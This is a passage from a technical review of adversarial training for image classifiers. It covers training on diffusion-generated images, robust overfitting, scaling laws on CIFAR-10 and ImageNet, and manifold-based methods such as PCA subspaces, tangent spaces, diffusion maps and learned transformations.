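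A generator that takes the class as an input can supply the labels. Gowal and colleagues instead used a generator without class labels and labelled its output with an ordinary classifier that had 95.68% accuracy on test images. The labels can be less accurate than that. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a Wide ResNet (a common type of image classifier) with 36 million parameters still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

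### Why robust training needs more data

Gowal and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that the data needed for robust learning grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions. A simple example shows how an attack can increase the data needed.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses a single example from the first class as its weights gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right. The weights are very noisy, but their errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the score.

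Now suppose an attacker changes every value by 0.5. Moving each value up or down according to the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The errors in the weights now add up instead of cancelling, and robust accuracy is close to zero. If the classifier averages ten examples to get its weights, the errors shrink and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

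Real networks show a related problem called robust overfitting. After a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) credit Rice and colleagues (2020) with first observing this. They say that its cause is still debated, but that many researchers blame a shortage of data.

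Their experiments support that view. They trained the 36-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of generated images. Every run processed 20 million images in total, so the runs differed in the variety of images and not in the amount of training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, at ε = 8/255.

| Generated images available | Best point in training | End of training |
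|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting has disappeared with 500,000 generated images. Beyond that, the gains are small, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Training length also matters, since a run this long can use at most about 16 million of the 50 million generated images. The same network reached 67.31% with 20 million images and six times as much training (in larger batches).

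### How close must generated images be to real ones?

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, prove a bound on how much robustness can change between generated and real images. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that h gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} \|x'-x\|\Big]$$

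If D is the distribution of real images, D̃ is that of generated ones, and every class is equally common in both, then for any classifier

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

Here cwd is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images of each class, averaged over the classes.

The bound follows from pairing each real image with a generated image of the same class and adding distances. If the two images are 0.1 apart and the generated image is 0.4 from its nearest error, then the real image is between 0.3 and 0.5 from its own nearest error. Averaging over the best possible pairing gives the bound.

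If a generator's distribution is close to the real one, a classifier that is robust on generated images is therefore nearly as robust on real images. The classifier must still be robust across the whole generated distribution, not just on its training samples. Drawing more samples helps with that but can't bring the generated distribution closer to the real one.

The bound has limited practical use because it concerns an average distance, not the share of images still classified correctly under perturbations up to size ε. It may also be loose. The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. ARC is the area between the curve of the network's accuracy against perturbation size and the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

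The conditional Wasserstein distance is provably at least four times ARC. ARC was 0.06 for the diffusion model DDPM and 0.32 for StyleGAN, so the distances are at least 0.24 and 1.28. If these are L2 distances, as their size suggests, the bound for StyleGAN exceeds the usual L2 perturbation limit of about 0.5 and guarantees nothing at that limit.

ARC is more useful for ranking generators. For each of seven generators, Sehwag and colleagues trained a small network on a million generated images and no real ones, then tested its robust accuracy on real images. DDPM images gave 53.1% and StyleGAN images 45.0%, compared with 48.7% for the 50,000 real training images. ARC ranked all seven generators in the same order as robust accuracy did. The usual measure of image quality, Fréchet inception distance (FID), wrongly ranked StyleGAN first. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images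 inside a pretrained vision network, and lower values are better. Gowal and colleagues also found that DDPM images helped more than images from StyleGAN2, a newer version of StyleGAN, although StyleGAN2 had the better FID.

FID is more informative when the images come from the same diffusion model. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of denoising steps in a newer model, EDM, from five to 20, FID fell from 35.54 to 1.82 and robust accuracy rose from 57.78% to 63.35%.

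Generated images would add little if they were just copies of training images. Gowal and colleagues checked this by finding the nearest neighbour of each generated image among training images, test images and other generated images, using distances between a vision network's features. For DDPM, 29.29% of the neighbours were training images and 29.17% were test images. If DDPM were copying its training images, the first figure would be far higher than the second. When they blended pairs of training images instead, 90% of the results were closest to a training image.

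Even unrealistic images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of each class and drew a million very blurry samples. Adding these raised the robust accuracy of the 36-million-parameter network by 0.93 points, compared with 6.29 points for DDPM images. Ten runs without generated data had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the smaller gain is probably real, although it is the best result from several mixing proportions. Most, but not all, of the benefit of extra data therefore depends on modelling the manifold well.

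Gowal and colleagues explain this result with three conditions. The labelling classifier must be right on realistic images, and the generator must not produce images that fool that classifier but must have some chance of producing every kind of real image. These conditions are enough for a classifier with unlimited capacity. A smaller classifier has to use its capacity on realistic images, so it needs a generator that matches the real data closely.

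### Results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table lists the largest models from three studies. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined images from EDM and two other generators. They found that training a network with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs). The rough compute figures in the last column come from this formula.

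| | No generated data (2020) | Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Wang and colleagues (2023) | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | – | DDPM | EDM | Three generators |
| FID | – | about 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.65–1.82 |
| Different generated images | – | 100 million | 50 million | 300 million |
| Images processed in training | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million | 500 million |
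| Network parameters | 267 million | 267 million | 267 million | 366 million |
| Clean accuracy | 85.29% | 88.74% | 93.25% | 93.68% |
| Robust accuracy | 57.14% | 66.10% | 70.69% | 73.71% |
| Classifier training, FLOPs | – | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

From 2021 to 2023, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points without a larger network or longer training. Most of this gain probably comes from the better generator, although Wang and colleagues also used the generator to supply the labels. The next 3 points took about seven times as much compute. Some of that extra compute may have been avoidable, because Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with the compute budget of Wang and colleagues and a network of only 79 million parameters. At about the same time as Gowal and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues had reached 60.6% with DDPM images and a network of 46 million parameters.

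Adversarial training also loses less clean accuracy when it uses generated data. Wang and colleagues report 96.15% clean accuracy for their 36-million-parameter network after normal training. Adversarial training without generated images reached 84.41% at its best point. Adding 20 million generated images and training for longer raised this to 92.44%, which closed about two thirds of the gap.

The same approach has improved certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee against every perturbation within the limit, not only the attacks researchers try. Sehwag and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 66.2% with 10 million generated images. An earlier method with 500,000 extra real photographs had reached 63.8%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes similar experiments with up to 10 million images from EDM.

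The gains are much smaller on larger datasets. Gowal and colleagues used 5 million DDPM images to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet from 44.44% to 45.30% at ε = 4/255. Sehwag and colleagues gained 0.3 points on a 64 × 64 pixel version. ImageNet already has over a million training images, so a lack of data may limit robustness less. Its images are also harder to generate.

Results on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, show how much the generator's own training data matters. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM on TinyImageNet alone, robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40%. With an EDM trained on the full ImageNet and the same length of training, accuracy reached 31.30%, although that run also used a larger share of generated images. Much of the larger gain may come from ImageNet photographs that the classifier never saw directly.

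The 73.71% was a record in 2024 and may have been beaten since. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues wrote that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models in a second way, by aligning the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training. It reports consistent improvements across several datasets.

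### How far can more data go?

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 200 training runs to estimate how the adversarial loss L depends on the number of parameters N and training images D:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

A and B are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on the generator's FID. Because the exponent is only 0.23, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 20 times as many images.

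For a perfect generator, with an FID of 0, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. For an FID of 1.65, that of the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues used, the fitted values give about 84%. More images from the same generators would therefore not be enough to reach 90%. They estimate that, even with perfect data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times the compute used for their best model.

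Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then looked at all 2,629 attacked images that this model misclassified, to see whether people could classify them. In 727 cases, the attacked image no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those cases, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. If people are right on every image that the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

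This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the training runs and three colleagues are a small sample. The images were also perturbed to fool one particular network, and a better network would face different ones. But the study does show that limiting perturbations to 8/255 doesn't always preserve the label. About 7% of the test images became invalid, and when Bartoldson and colleagues excluded them, their model's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%.

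The attacks used in training can cause the same problem. In one example, a horse looked partly like a dog after the ten-step training attack but kept the label "horse". On-manifold training has a similar weakness when a decoded image crosses into another class.

### The cost compared with a latent search

Both methods need a trained generator. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used a published EDM that other researchers had trained on the same 50,000 training images, so they only needed compute for sampling and for training the classifier.

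Sampling 5 million images took 10.92 hours on four A100 processors. At that rate, 50 million images take about 440 processor-hours. Training the 267-million-parameter classifier on 100 million images took about 2,650 processor-hours, so sampling accounted for roughly a seventh of the combined time. The images also need about 150 gigabytes of storage, while latent codes for the original training set need very little.

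A latent search through the same diffusion model would take far more compute than sampling from it. Sampling runs the denoising chain forward once per image. A five-step search runs it forward and backward five times, which is about ten times as much work if both directions take equal compute. For the 100 million images processed in training, the search would add about 8,700 processor-hours, more than three times as many as training the classifier takes. Searching a GAN would take much less compute.

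Most of the extra computation from using generated data goes into longer adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an adversarial update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because it includes a ten-step attack. The best results also came from processing 10 to 50 times as many images as the 2020 model. Without generated data, training for that long would have caused severe robust overfitting.

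### Can fewer images do the same job?

Better images have reduced the number needed more than any selection method so far. With 1 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues' smaller network reached 63.35% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million DDPM images and five times as much training to reach 63.38% with a network of the same size. Based on the timings above, the EDM run would take roughly 140 processor-hours, including sampling.

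Wang and colleagues selected that million from 5 million samples by keeping the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier classified most confidently. They don't compare this with a random million. Using all 5 million gave 64.05% for the same amount of training, so selection saved storage but didn't improve accuracy or reduce sampling time. Selection may also remove unusual images, which are probably the most useful for covering the manifold. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* chose its million at random to avoid this bias.

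Sehwag and colleagues kept the generated images that were hardest to distinguish from real ones under attack. This raised robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points for one type of norm and 0.2 for the other, compared with random selection. These gains are small given that the method needs an additional adversarially trained network.

Another way to save computation is to attack fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch and train normally on the rest. They prefer images near the decision boundary, where the correct class scores close to the highest-scoring wrong class. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.25% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter at random.

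The method saved less time than one might expect. It cut training from 256 minutes to 199, or by 22%, although Ye and colleagues describe the speedup as nearly twofold. Their full adversarial training is also a weak baseline, since Gowal and colleagues report 50.64% accuracy for the same type of network, ResNet-18, without generated data and under stronger attacks. The method could be combined with generated images, but Ye and colleagues only tested it on the original datasets.

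### Protection against larger, natural-looking changes

Gowal, Sehwag, Wang, Bartoldson and their colleagues measured robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations, but not to latent attacks or to the fog, snow and warping attacks that Lin and colleagues used. Such tests are still needed when AutoAttack accuracy is high, because standard adversarial training left Lin and colleagues' classifier vulnerable to latent attacks.

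Generated data could still help against these larger changes. Stutz and colleagues found that latent attacks succeeded less often as the number of training images grew, and millions of generated images might have a similar effect. But the generator draws its images at random, while a latent attack searches for the rare ones that the classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues found, using their spheres dataset, that such errors can remain even after training on 50 million points.

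Settling this would take fairly little compute. Gowal et al. and Sehwag et al. have published their trained classifiers, so researchers could run latent attacks on them without training anything except perhaps a generator. The attacks should use a different generator from the one that supplied the training data.

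## Can simple geometry estimated from the training data replace a generative model?

Simple geometry can replace a generative model only in part. The directions in which the data vary can be estimated from the training images with far less computation than it takes to fit a large generative model. Methods that use these directions have raised clean accuracy by a few points at most, and they have added little or no robustness to norm-bounded perturbations beyond that of standard adversarial training. The method that needs the least computation fits one flat space to each class. More demanding methods estimate a tangent space at every image or use kernels to fit a curved surface.

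### Principal directions of each class

Xiao and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the training images in each class. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the class, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. They keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the rows of a matrix A_y and let the attack move only along these:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x + A_y^{\top}\zeta),\, y\big)$$

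Each entry of ζ is the distance moved along one eigenvector. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the perturbation has the same L2 norm as ζ, and ordinary PGD can search over ζ under an L2 limit. Under an L∞ limit, returning to the permitted set after each step would require solving a separate optimization problem.

Suppose a class consists of four images with two pixels each: (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). Their variance is 2.25 along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and 0.25 along (0.71, −0.71). If we keep only the first direction, an attack can brighten or darken both pixels equally but can't change the contrast between them. Let the gradient of the loss be (3, −1) and ε be 0.5. The restricted attack adds (0.35, 0.35), which raises the loss by about 0.71. An unrestricted attack adds (0.47, −0.16) and raises it by about 1.58.

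The method needs no decoder or inversion. For CIFAR-10, it takes one 3,072 × 3,072 covariance matrix per class, computed once. The attack also starts from the original image instead of a reconstruction, so it avoids the blur of a weak VAE. But the method needs enough images per class, because n images can vary in at most n − 1 directions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has 500. At least 2,573 of the 3,072 eigenvectors of a CIFAR-100 class therefore have zero variance, and their order is arbitrary.

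On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks along the top directions did more damage than attacks along the same number of bottom ones. For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report 58.74% accuracy against attacks along the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% against attacks along the top 1,000, yet they conclude that the top directions are more dangerous. They probably swapped the two labels. Both figures are also below the 73.22% that they report for the same network under an unrestricted attack. If all the attacks used the same ε, the unrestricted attack missed perturbations that were available to it, but the subspace attacks may have used a larger ε.

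In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues train classifiers on these attacks. With no directions this is normal training, and with all 3,072 it is standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 96.17% with the top 100 directions. They report 92.14% for normal training and 95.71% for adversarial training, but these two figures are probably also swapped, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and did so in their CIFAR-100 results, from 80.34% to 67.18%. If 95.71% belongs to normal training, the top 100 directions gained 0.46 points, or 46 test images, and that was the best of several settings. Wang and colleagues got 96.15% from normal training of a similar network. On CIFAR-100, training on the top 100 directions only matched normal training.

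Robustness to unrestricted attacks did not improve, and Xiao and colleagues describe the method as worse than standard adversarial training. One CIFAR-100 result looks like an exception but probably isn't. Training on the bottom 3,000 directions gave 42.89% robust accuracy, compared with 24.60% for standard adversarial training. Leaving out just 72 directions is unlikely to add 18 points, and elsewhere the paper reports 43.92% for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, which is slightly higher than 42.89%.

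We shouldn't expect one either. Let S be the set of perturbations inside the subspace and B the full ball of perturbations up to size ε. Since S is part of B,

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in B} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Training on S lowers the left side of the inequality, which may be far below the right. In the two-pixel example, the restricted attack found less than half of the possible rise in loss. In the Gaussian model of Xiao and colleagues, training in the subspace increases the fitted variances there just as standard adversarial training would, and leaves all the others unchanged. The classifier therefore still relies heavily on the low-variance directions outside the subspace, which a pixel attack exploits. Although the inequality holds for each image, training on S could still do better on test images by overfitting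 less, but the experiments give no sign of that.

### Tangent directions at each image

A single flat space describes a curved manifold poorly. For example, points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in both directions of the plane, so the choice of a single principal direction is arbitrary, and keeping both allows steps straight off the circle. The tangent changes from point to point, so it has to be estimated separately at each image.

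Local PCA is the simplest way to estimate the geometry from the training data. It finds an image's nearest neighbours and computes their principal directions, much as Stutz and colleagues did with 50 neighbours on EMNIST. It requires no training, but the neighbours must be close enough for the surface between them to be almost flat, and image datasets are too sparse for that. Suppose the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class evenly filled a 26-dimensional ball, where 26 is the top of the range Pope and colleagues estimated. The 50 images nearest the centre would extend to 84% of the ball's radius, so their principal directions would describe almost the whole class.

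The neighbours may also belong to the wrong class. *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) found that the nearest neighbours of 500 CIFAR-10 images came from other classes more often than from the images' own. Searching only within an image's class avoids this but leaves only a tenth of the data to search. Noise causes further errors. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) tested local PCA on points scattered around a circle, using 20, 40 and 60 neighbours. The method estimated the tangent correctly where the points were clean but not where they were noisy.

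Even an exact tangent is only useful for short steps, because the error grows roughly with the square of the step. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 away from the circle, while a step of 0.5 ends 0.12 away.

A small autoencoder can learn tangent directions from all the images together. Changing one entry of the latent code slightly moves the decoded image in one tangent direction, so a code with k entries gives k directions. Yu and colleagues get their tangent spaces this way, from a VAE or a type of GAN, and use them to train classifiers with few labels. They add two penalties to the ordinary loss:

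$$R_{\text{tangent}}(x) = \max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon,\; r\in T_x} D\big(p(y\mid x),\, p(y\mid x+r)\big), \qquad R_{\text{normal}}(x) = \max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon,\; r\perp T_x} D\big(p(y\mid x),\, p(y\mid x+r)\big)$$

Here T_x is the tangent space at x, p(y | x) is now the classifier's output, and D measures how much that output changes. Neither penalty involves the true label, so unlabelled images can contribute. Finding the worst perturbation takes only a few extra passes through the networks. To save computation, Yu and colleagues keep the second perturbation perpendicular to the tangent perturbation rather than to the whole tangent space. Their codes have 128 numbers, so the second perturbation may still have components along the other 127 tangent directions.

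They compare this with virtual adversarial training, an earlier method that applies the same kind of penalty in all directions at once. The table gives the test error without data augmentation, using tangents from a VAE. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Perturbations penalized | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions at once | 27.69% | 4.28% | 13.15% |
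| Tangent only | 26.45% | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal only | 27.83% | 4.05% | 15.91% |
| Tangent and normal | 23.35% | 3.80% | 12.06% |

Using both penalties gave the lowest error on all three datasets. The tangent penalty alone, which most resembles on-manifold training, did worse than the older method on SVHN and CIFAR-10. These experiments measured error on clean images, not robustness, so they support only the first benefit claimed for manifold methods.

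Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that a generator can provide useful tangent directions without producing realistic images. The VAE worked better than the GAN even though the GAN produced more detailed images. They tentatively attribute this to the VAE's greater variety. Accuracy still depends on how well the tangents are estimated. On an artificial dataset of two noisy rings with six labelled points, the error was 23.80% for virtual adversarial training, 12.45% with tangents from a rough autoencoder and 9.90% with the true tangents.

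### Using tangents to choose which images to attack

Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, use tangent spaces more sparingly. Their method, TART, never searches along the manifold. It runs an ordinary PGD attack on every image in a batch and measures how much of each perturbation δ lies in the tangent space:

$$\big\|A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}\delta\big\|_2$$

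The columns of A are the tangent directions at the image, which TART estimates with a small convolutional autoencoder. TART then trains on adversarial versions of the half of the batch with the largest values and clean versions of the rest. Yi and colleagues argue that perturbations nearly perpendicular to the manifold distort the decision boundary and reduce clean accuracy.

They averaged three training runs, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracies come from the end of training.

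| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.72% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 81.53% | 35.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | TART | 83.47% | 36.58% |
| TinyImageNet | Normal | 55.97% | 0.32% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard adversarial | 49.94% | 25.34% |
| TinyImageNet | TART | 53.19% | 25.11% |

TART recovered about a fifth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and about half on TinyImageNet, while robust accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, combining TART with three other adversarial training methods, including TRADES, also preserved robustness.

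Pixel robustness survives in TART, although it disappeared in on-manifold training, because the perturbations that TART keeps are still mostly off the manifold. Yi and colleagues measured the angle between ordinary adversarial perturbations and the tangent space for a normally trained network and found an average of 74° and a minimum of 57°. At 74°, only about 8% of a perturbation's squared length lies in the tangent space, and at 57° about 30%. The classifier therefore still trains on changes in the directions that a pixel attack uses.

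It is less certain whether the tangents cause the gain in clean accuracy. TART leaves half of each batch clean, which would tend to raise clean accuracy whichever images it left. Yi and colleagues also found that the loss was lower in batches whose perturbations had larger tangential components, so TART may simply be dropping the hardest examples. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't include a run that attacks a random half of each batch, or the half with the lowest loss. Attacking a random half would probably have reduced robustness somewhat, since Ye and colleagues lost about 8 points when they attacked a random quarter.

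The best evidence that direction matters comes from artificial data on a hemisphere, where the tangents are known exactly. Yi and colleagues compared TART on these data with a reversed version that attacks the points whose perturbations are least tangential. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. For example, with four classes in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.03, TART reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version.

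The theoretical argument for TART is weaker. It relies on a proof that a classifier's error rates on clean data P and on the training distribution Q differ by at most 4 · TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. If the clean data lie exactly on a manifold, any perturbation off it, however small, produces inputs that have probability zero under P. With half of each batch perturbed, TV is then about 0.5 and the bound is about 2, which is uninformative because error rates can't differ by more than 1. The bound also doesn't account for how far the perturbations leave the manifold, which is what TART is meant to control.

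TART took only 1.24 times as long to train as standard adversarial training, because Yi and colleagues computed the tangent spaces in advance. But this requires storing two matrices per image, each with 3,072 rows and one column per tangent direction. With 100 directions at 32-bit precision, they take up about 2.5 megabytes per image, or 123 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Storing a single set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same space would halve this and give the same measurement.

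TART and every method it was compared with were also trained without random crops and flips, because the tangents were precomputed. This probably explains much of the low robust accuracy in the table. Wang and colleagues' network reached 54.37% on CIFAR-10 without generated images, against 36.58% for TART. A two-point gain in clean accuracy would not justify giving up that much robustness. The restriction may be avoidable, because a flip only reorders the pixels, and reordering the stored directions the same way gives the tangent space of the flipped image. TART's gain over a well-trained baseline will remain unknown until someone tests it with augmentation.

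### Fitting a curved surface with kernels

Mahler and colleagues aim to avoid both the neural network and the flat approximation. They build on diffusion maps, a technique for finding coordinates on a manifold from the similarities between data points. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to diffusion models.)

The first step is to compute a similarity for every pair of training images in a class:

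$$k(x,y) = h\!\left(\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\epsilon^2\, \rho(x)\,\rho(y)}\right)$$

The function h falls quickly towards zero as its argument grows, as e⁻ᶻ does. ρ(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, and ε is a bandwidth, not a perturbation limit, that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Dividing by ρ makes similarity fall more slowly where images are sparse and faster where they are dense. If the rate were the same everywhere, isolated images would lose their connection to the rest.

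The similarities form a matrix with one row and one column per image. Mahler and colleagues divide each row by its sum, then compute the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns every image one number, called a diffusion-map coordinate, and these numbers change as smoothly as possible across the data. For points on a circle, the first two informative eigenvectors are the cosine and sine of the angle, which together locate any point.

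An attack produces new images, which have no coordinates yet. The Nyström extension supplies them by averaging the coordinates of the training images, weighted by similarity:

$$\phi_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{k}(x,x_j)\,\phi_\ell(x_j)$$

Here φ_ℓ is the ℓ-th coordinate, λ_ℓ is its eigenvalue, and k̂ is the similarity after division by row sums. For a training image, the formula returns the image's existing coordinate.

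Mahler and colleagues turn this extension into a projection. They treat each pixel value as another function on the data, write it as a combination of the first L coordinates and evaluate that combination at the new image. In their tests, points away from the manifold moved to roughly the nearest point on it. With noisy points around a circle and L = 20, one or two rounds of projection brought points from all over the plane onto a smooth circle. With a larger L, the projection follows the data more closely, including its noise. They describe the behaviour far from the data as an observation and an open research question, so the projection is not guaranteed to find the nearest point for photographs.

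The attack also needs tangent directions. Mahler and colleagues look for vector fields, which assign a direction to every point. They choose fields that vary as smoothly as possible over the whole dataset, rather than fitting each image's neighbours separately. They measure roughness by adding up how much a field spreads out and how much it swirls. On the noisy circle where local PCA failed to find the tangent, the smoothest field still followed the circle. A d-dimensional manifold may need up to 2d such fields, because on some surfaces every smooth field is zero somewhere. A globe is one such surface, where any smooth wind pattern has a calm point.

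Each step of on-manifold PGD computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, keeps only its component in the tangent space and moves the image in that direction. The Nyström projection then corrects the error from this straight step by returning the image to the curved surface. Mahler and colleagues report finding on-manifold images that fool a neural-network classifier, and they can describe the changes in terms people understand. Training on such images should have the same strengths and weaknesses as training with a generator, including vulnerability to pixel attacks.

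The size of the similarity matrix grows with the square of the number of images, and the time for a full eigenvector computation grows with the cube. At 32-bit precision, the matrix takes 100 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, 10 gigabytes for the whole training set of 50,000, and would take about 6.6 terabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Fitting each class separately keeps the matrices small, and dropping the near-zero similarities between distant images shrinks them further. Each projection also compares the new image with every stored one. For a CIFAR-10 class, this takes about 15 million multiplications, which is small compared with a pass through a modern image classifier.

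Sparse data are probably a bigger obstacle than computation. The projection can only combine training images, and in high dimensions many of them are about equally similar to any new one. In the 26-dimensional ball from earlier, with h(z) = e⁻ᶻ, a bandwidth of 1 and ρ measured to the 50th neighbour, the nearest neighbour gets only 1.3 times the weight of the 50th, so the result is likely to be a blurred mixture. A narrower bandwidth gives the nearest image more weight, but then the projection tends to return images already in the training set. A neural generator has the same shortage of data, but its convolutional layers can reuse what they learn about edges and textures across the whole image, which a similarity based on straight-line pixel distance cannot do.

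The substitutes that need the least computation don't model the data. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, found that resizing images during a PGD attack raised its average success rate against other networks from 15.24% to 20.21% with negligible extra computation. Adding a learned starting perturbation brought this to 28.59%. Using some diffusion models instead of resizing added another 4 to 5 points but took longer. Their experiments concern attacks that transfer between networks, so it remains untested whether resizing would help as much for as little computation when training a defence.

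## Can known transformations, interpolation or learned features replace a generative model?

A classifier can train on hard but realistic images without a model of the whole data manifold. Knowing one way in which images vary, such as rotation or lighting, may be enough. Methods of this kind have improved accuracy on clean images and on naturally altered ones, but there is little evidence that they protect against strong norm-bounded attacks. One method that reportedly does protect against them keeps the usual pixel attack and uses the classifier's own features to steer it.

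### Searching over known transformations

Stutz and colleagues describe a change to an image with six numbers: two for shifting it, two for shearing it, one for its scale and one for its rotation. Training then solves

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{|t_1|,\dots,|t_6| \le \eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x_n;\,t);\,w),\, y_n\big)$$

Here T(x; t) is the transformed image, and η limits each of the six numbers in t. In this method, called adversarial transformation training, T replaces the decoder and acts on the original image, so the method needs no inversion and adds no VAE blur.

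PGD can search over t because the new image changes smoothly with t. Each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby original pixels. If a new pixel falls 30% of the way from an original pixel of brightness 0 to one of brightness 200, its brightness is 60. Moving it another 1% of the way raises that to 62. PGD uses these slopes to find a shift or rotation that raises the loss.

The transformation takes almost no computation compared with the classifier, so an update takes about as much computation as in standard adversarial training. In the earlier illustrative figures, an update with a five-step search takes 6 units, compared with 21 when the search goes through a GAN or VAE.

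On FONTS, the six numbers are the ones used to generate the data, so the method is equivalent to on-manifold training with the true manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the gain in accuracy had shrunk with the VAE-GANs, the method restored it. It also did better than applying the same transformations at random, so the search itself contributes to the gain.

Training with known transformations shouldn't improve pixel robustness much, because six parameters control at most six directions around a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 values. Stutz and colleagues found that it raised accuracy without a clear gain in pixel robustness, as on-manifold training did.

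The method also requires knowing which changes preserve the label. Turning a shirt upside down leaves it a shirt, but the same rotation turns a 6 into a 9. And many natural changes have no simple formula. The VAE-GAN search sometimes removed the collar of a pullover or the tail of an 8, which no combination of shifts and rotations can do.

### Learning one kind of change

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* replaces the fixed transformation with a general model of variation, G:

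$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(x,\delta);\,w),\, y\big)\Big]$$

G(x, δ) is the image x after a change described by δ, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. If G adds δ to the pixels and Δ limits the norm of δ, this is standard adversarial training. G can also be a few lines of code. One example colours the background of an MNIST digit by replacing every nearly black pixel with a chosen colour, so δ is the three numbers that specify the colour.

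For changes such as snowfall, G is a network that learns from unlabelled images. This is easier than modelling all the data, because the network is given a photograph of a street sign and only has to learn how snow changes it, not what street signs look like. The images G can make from one photograph form a surface with no more dimensions than δ has components.

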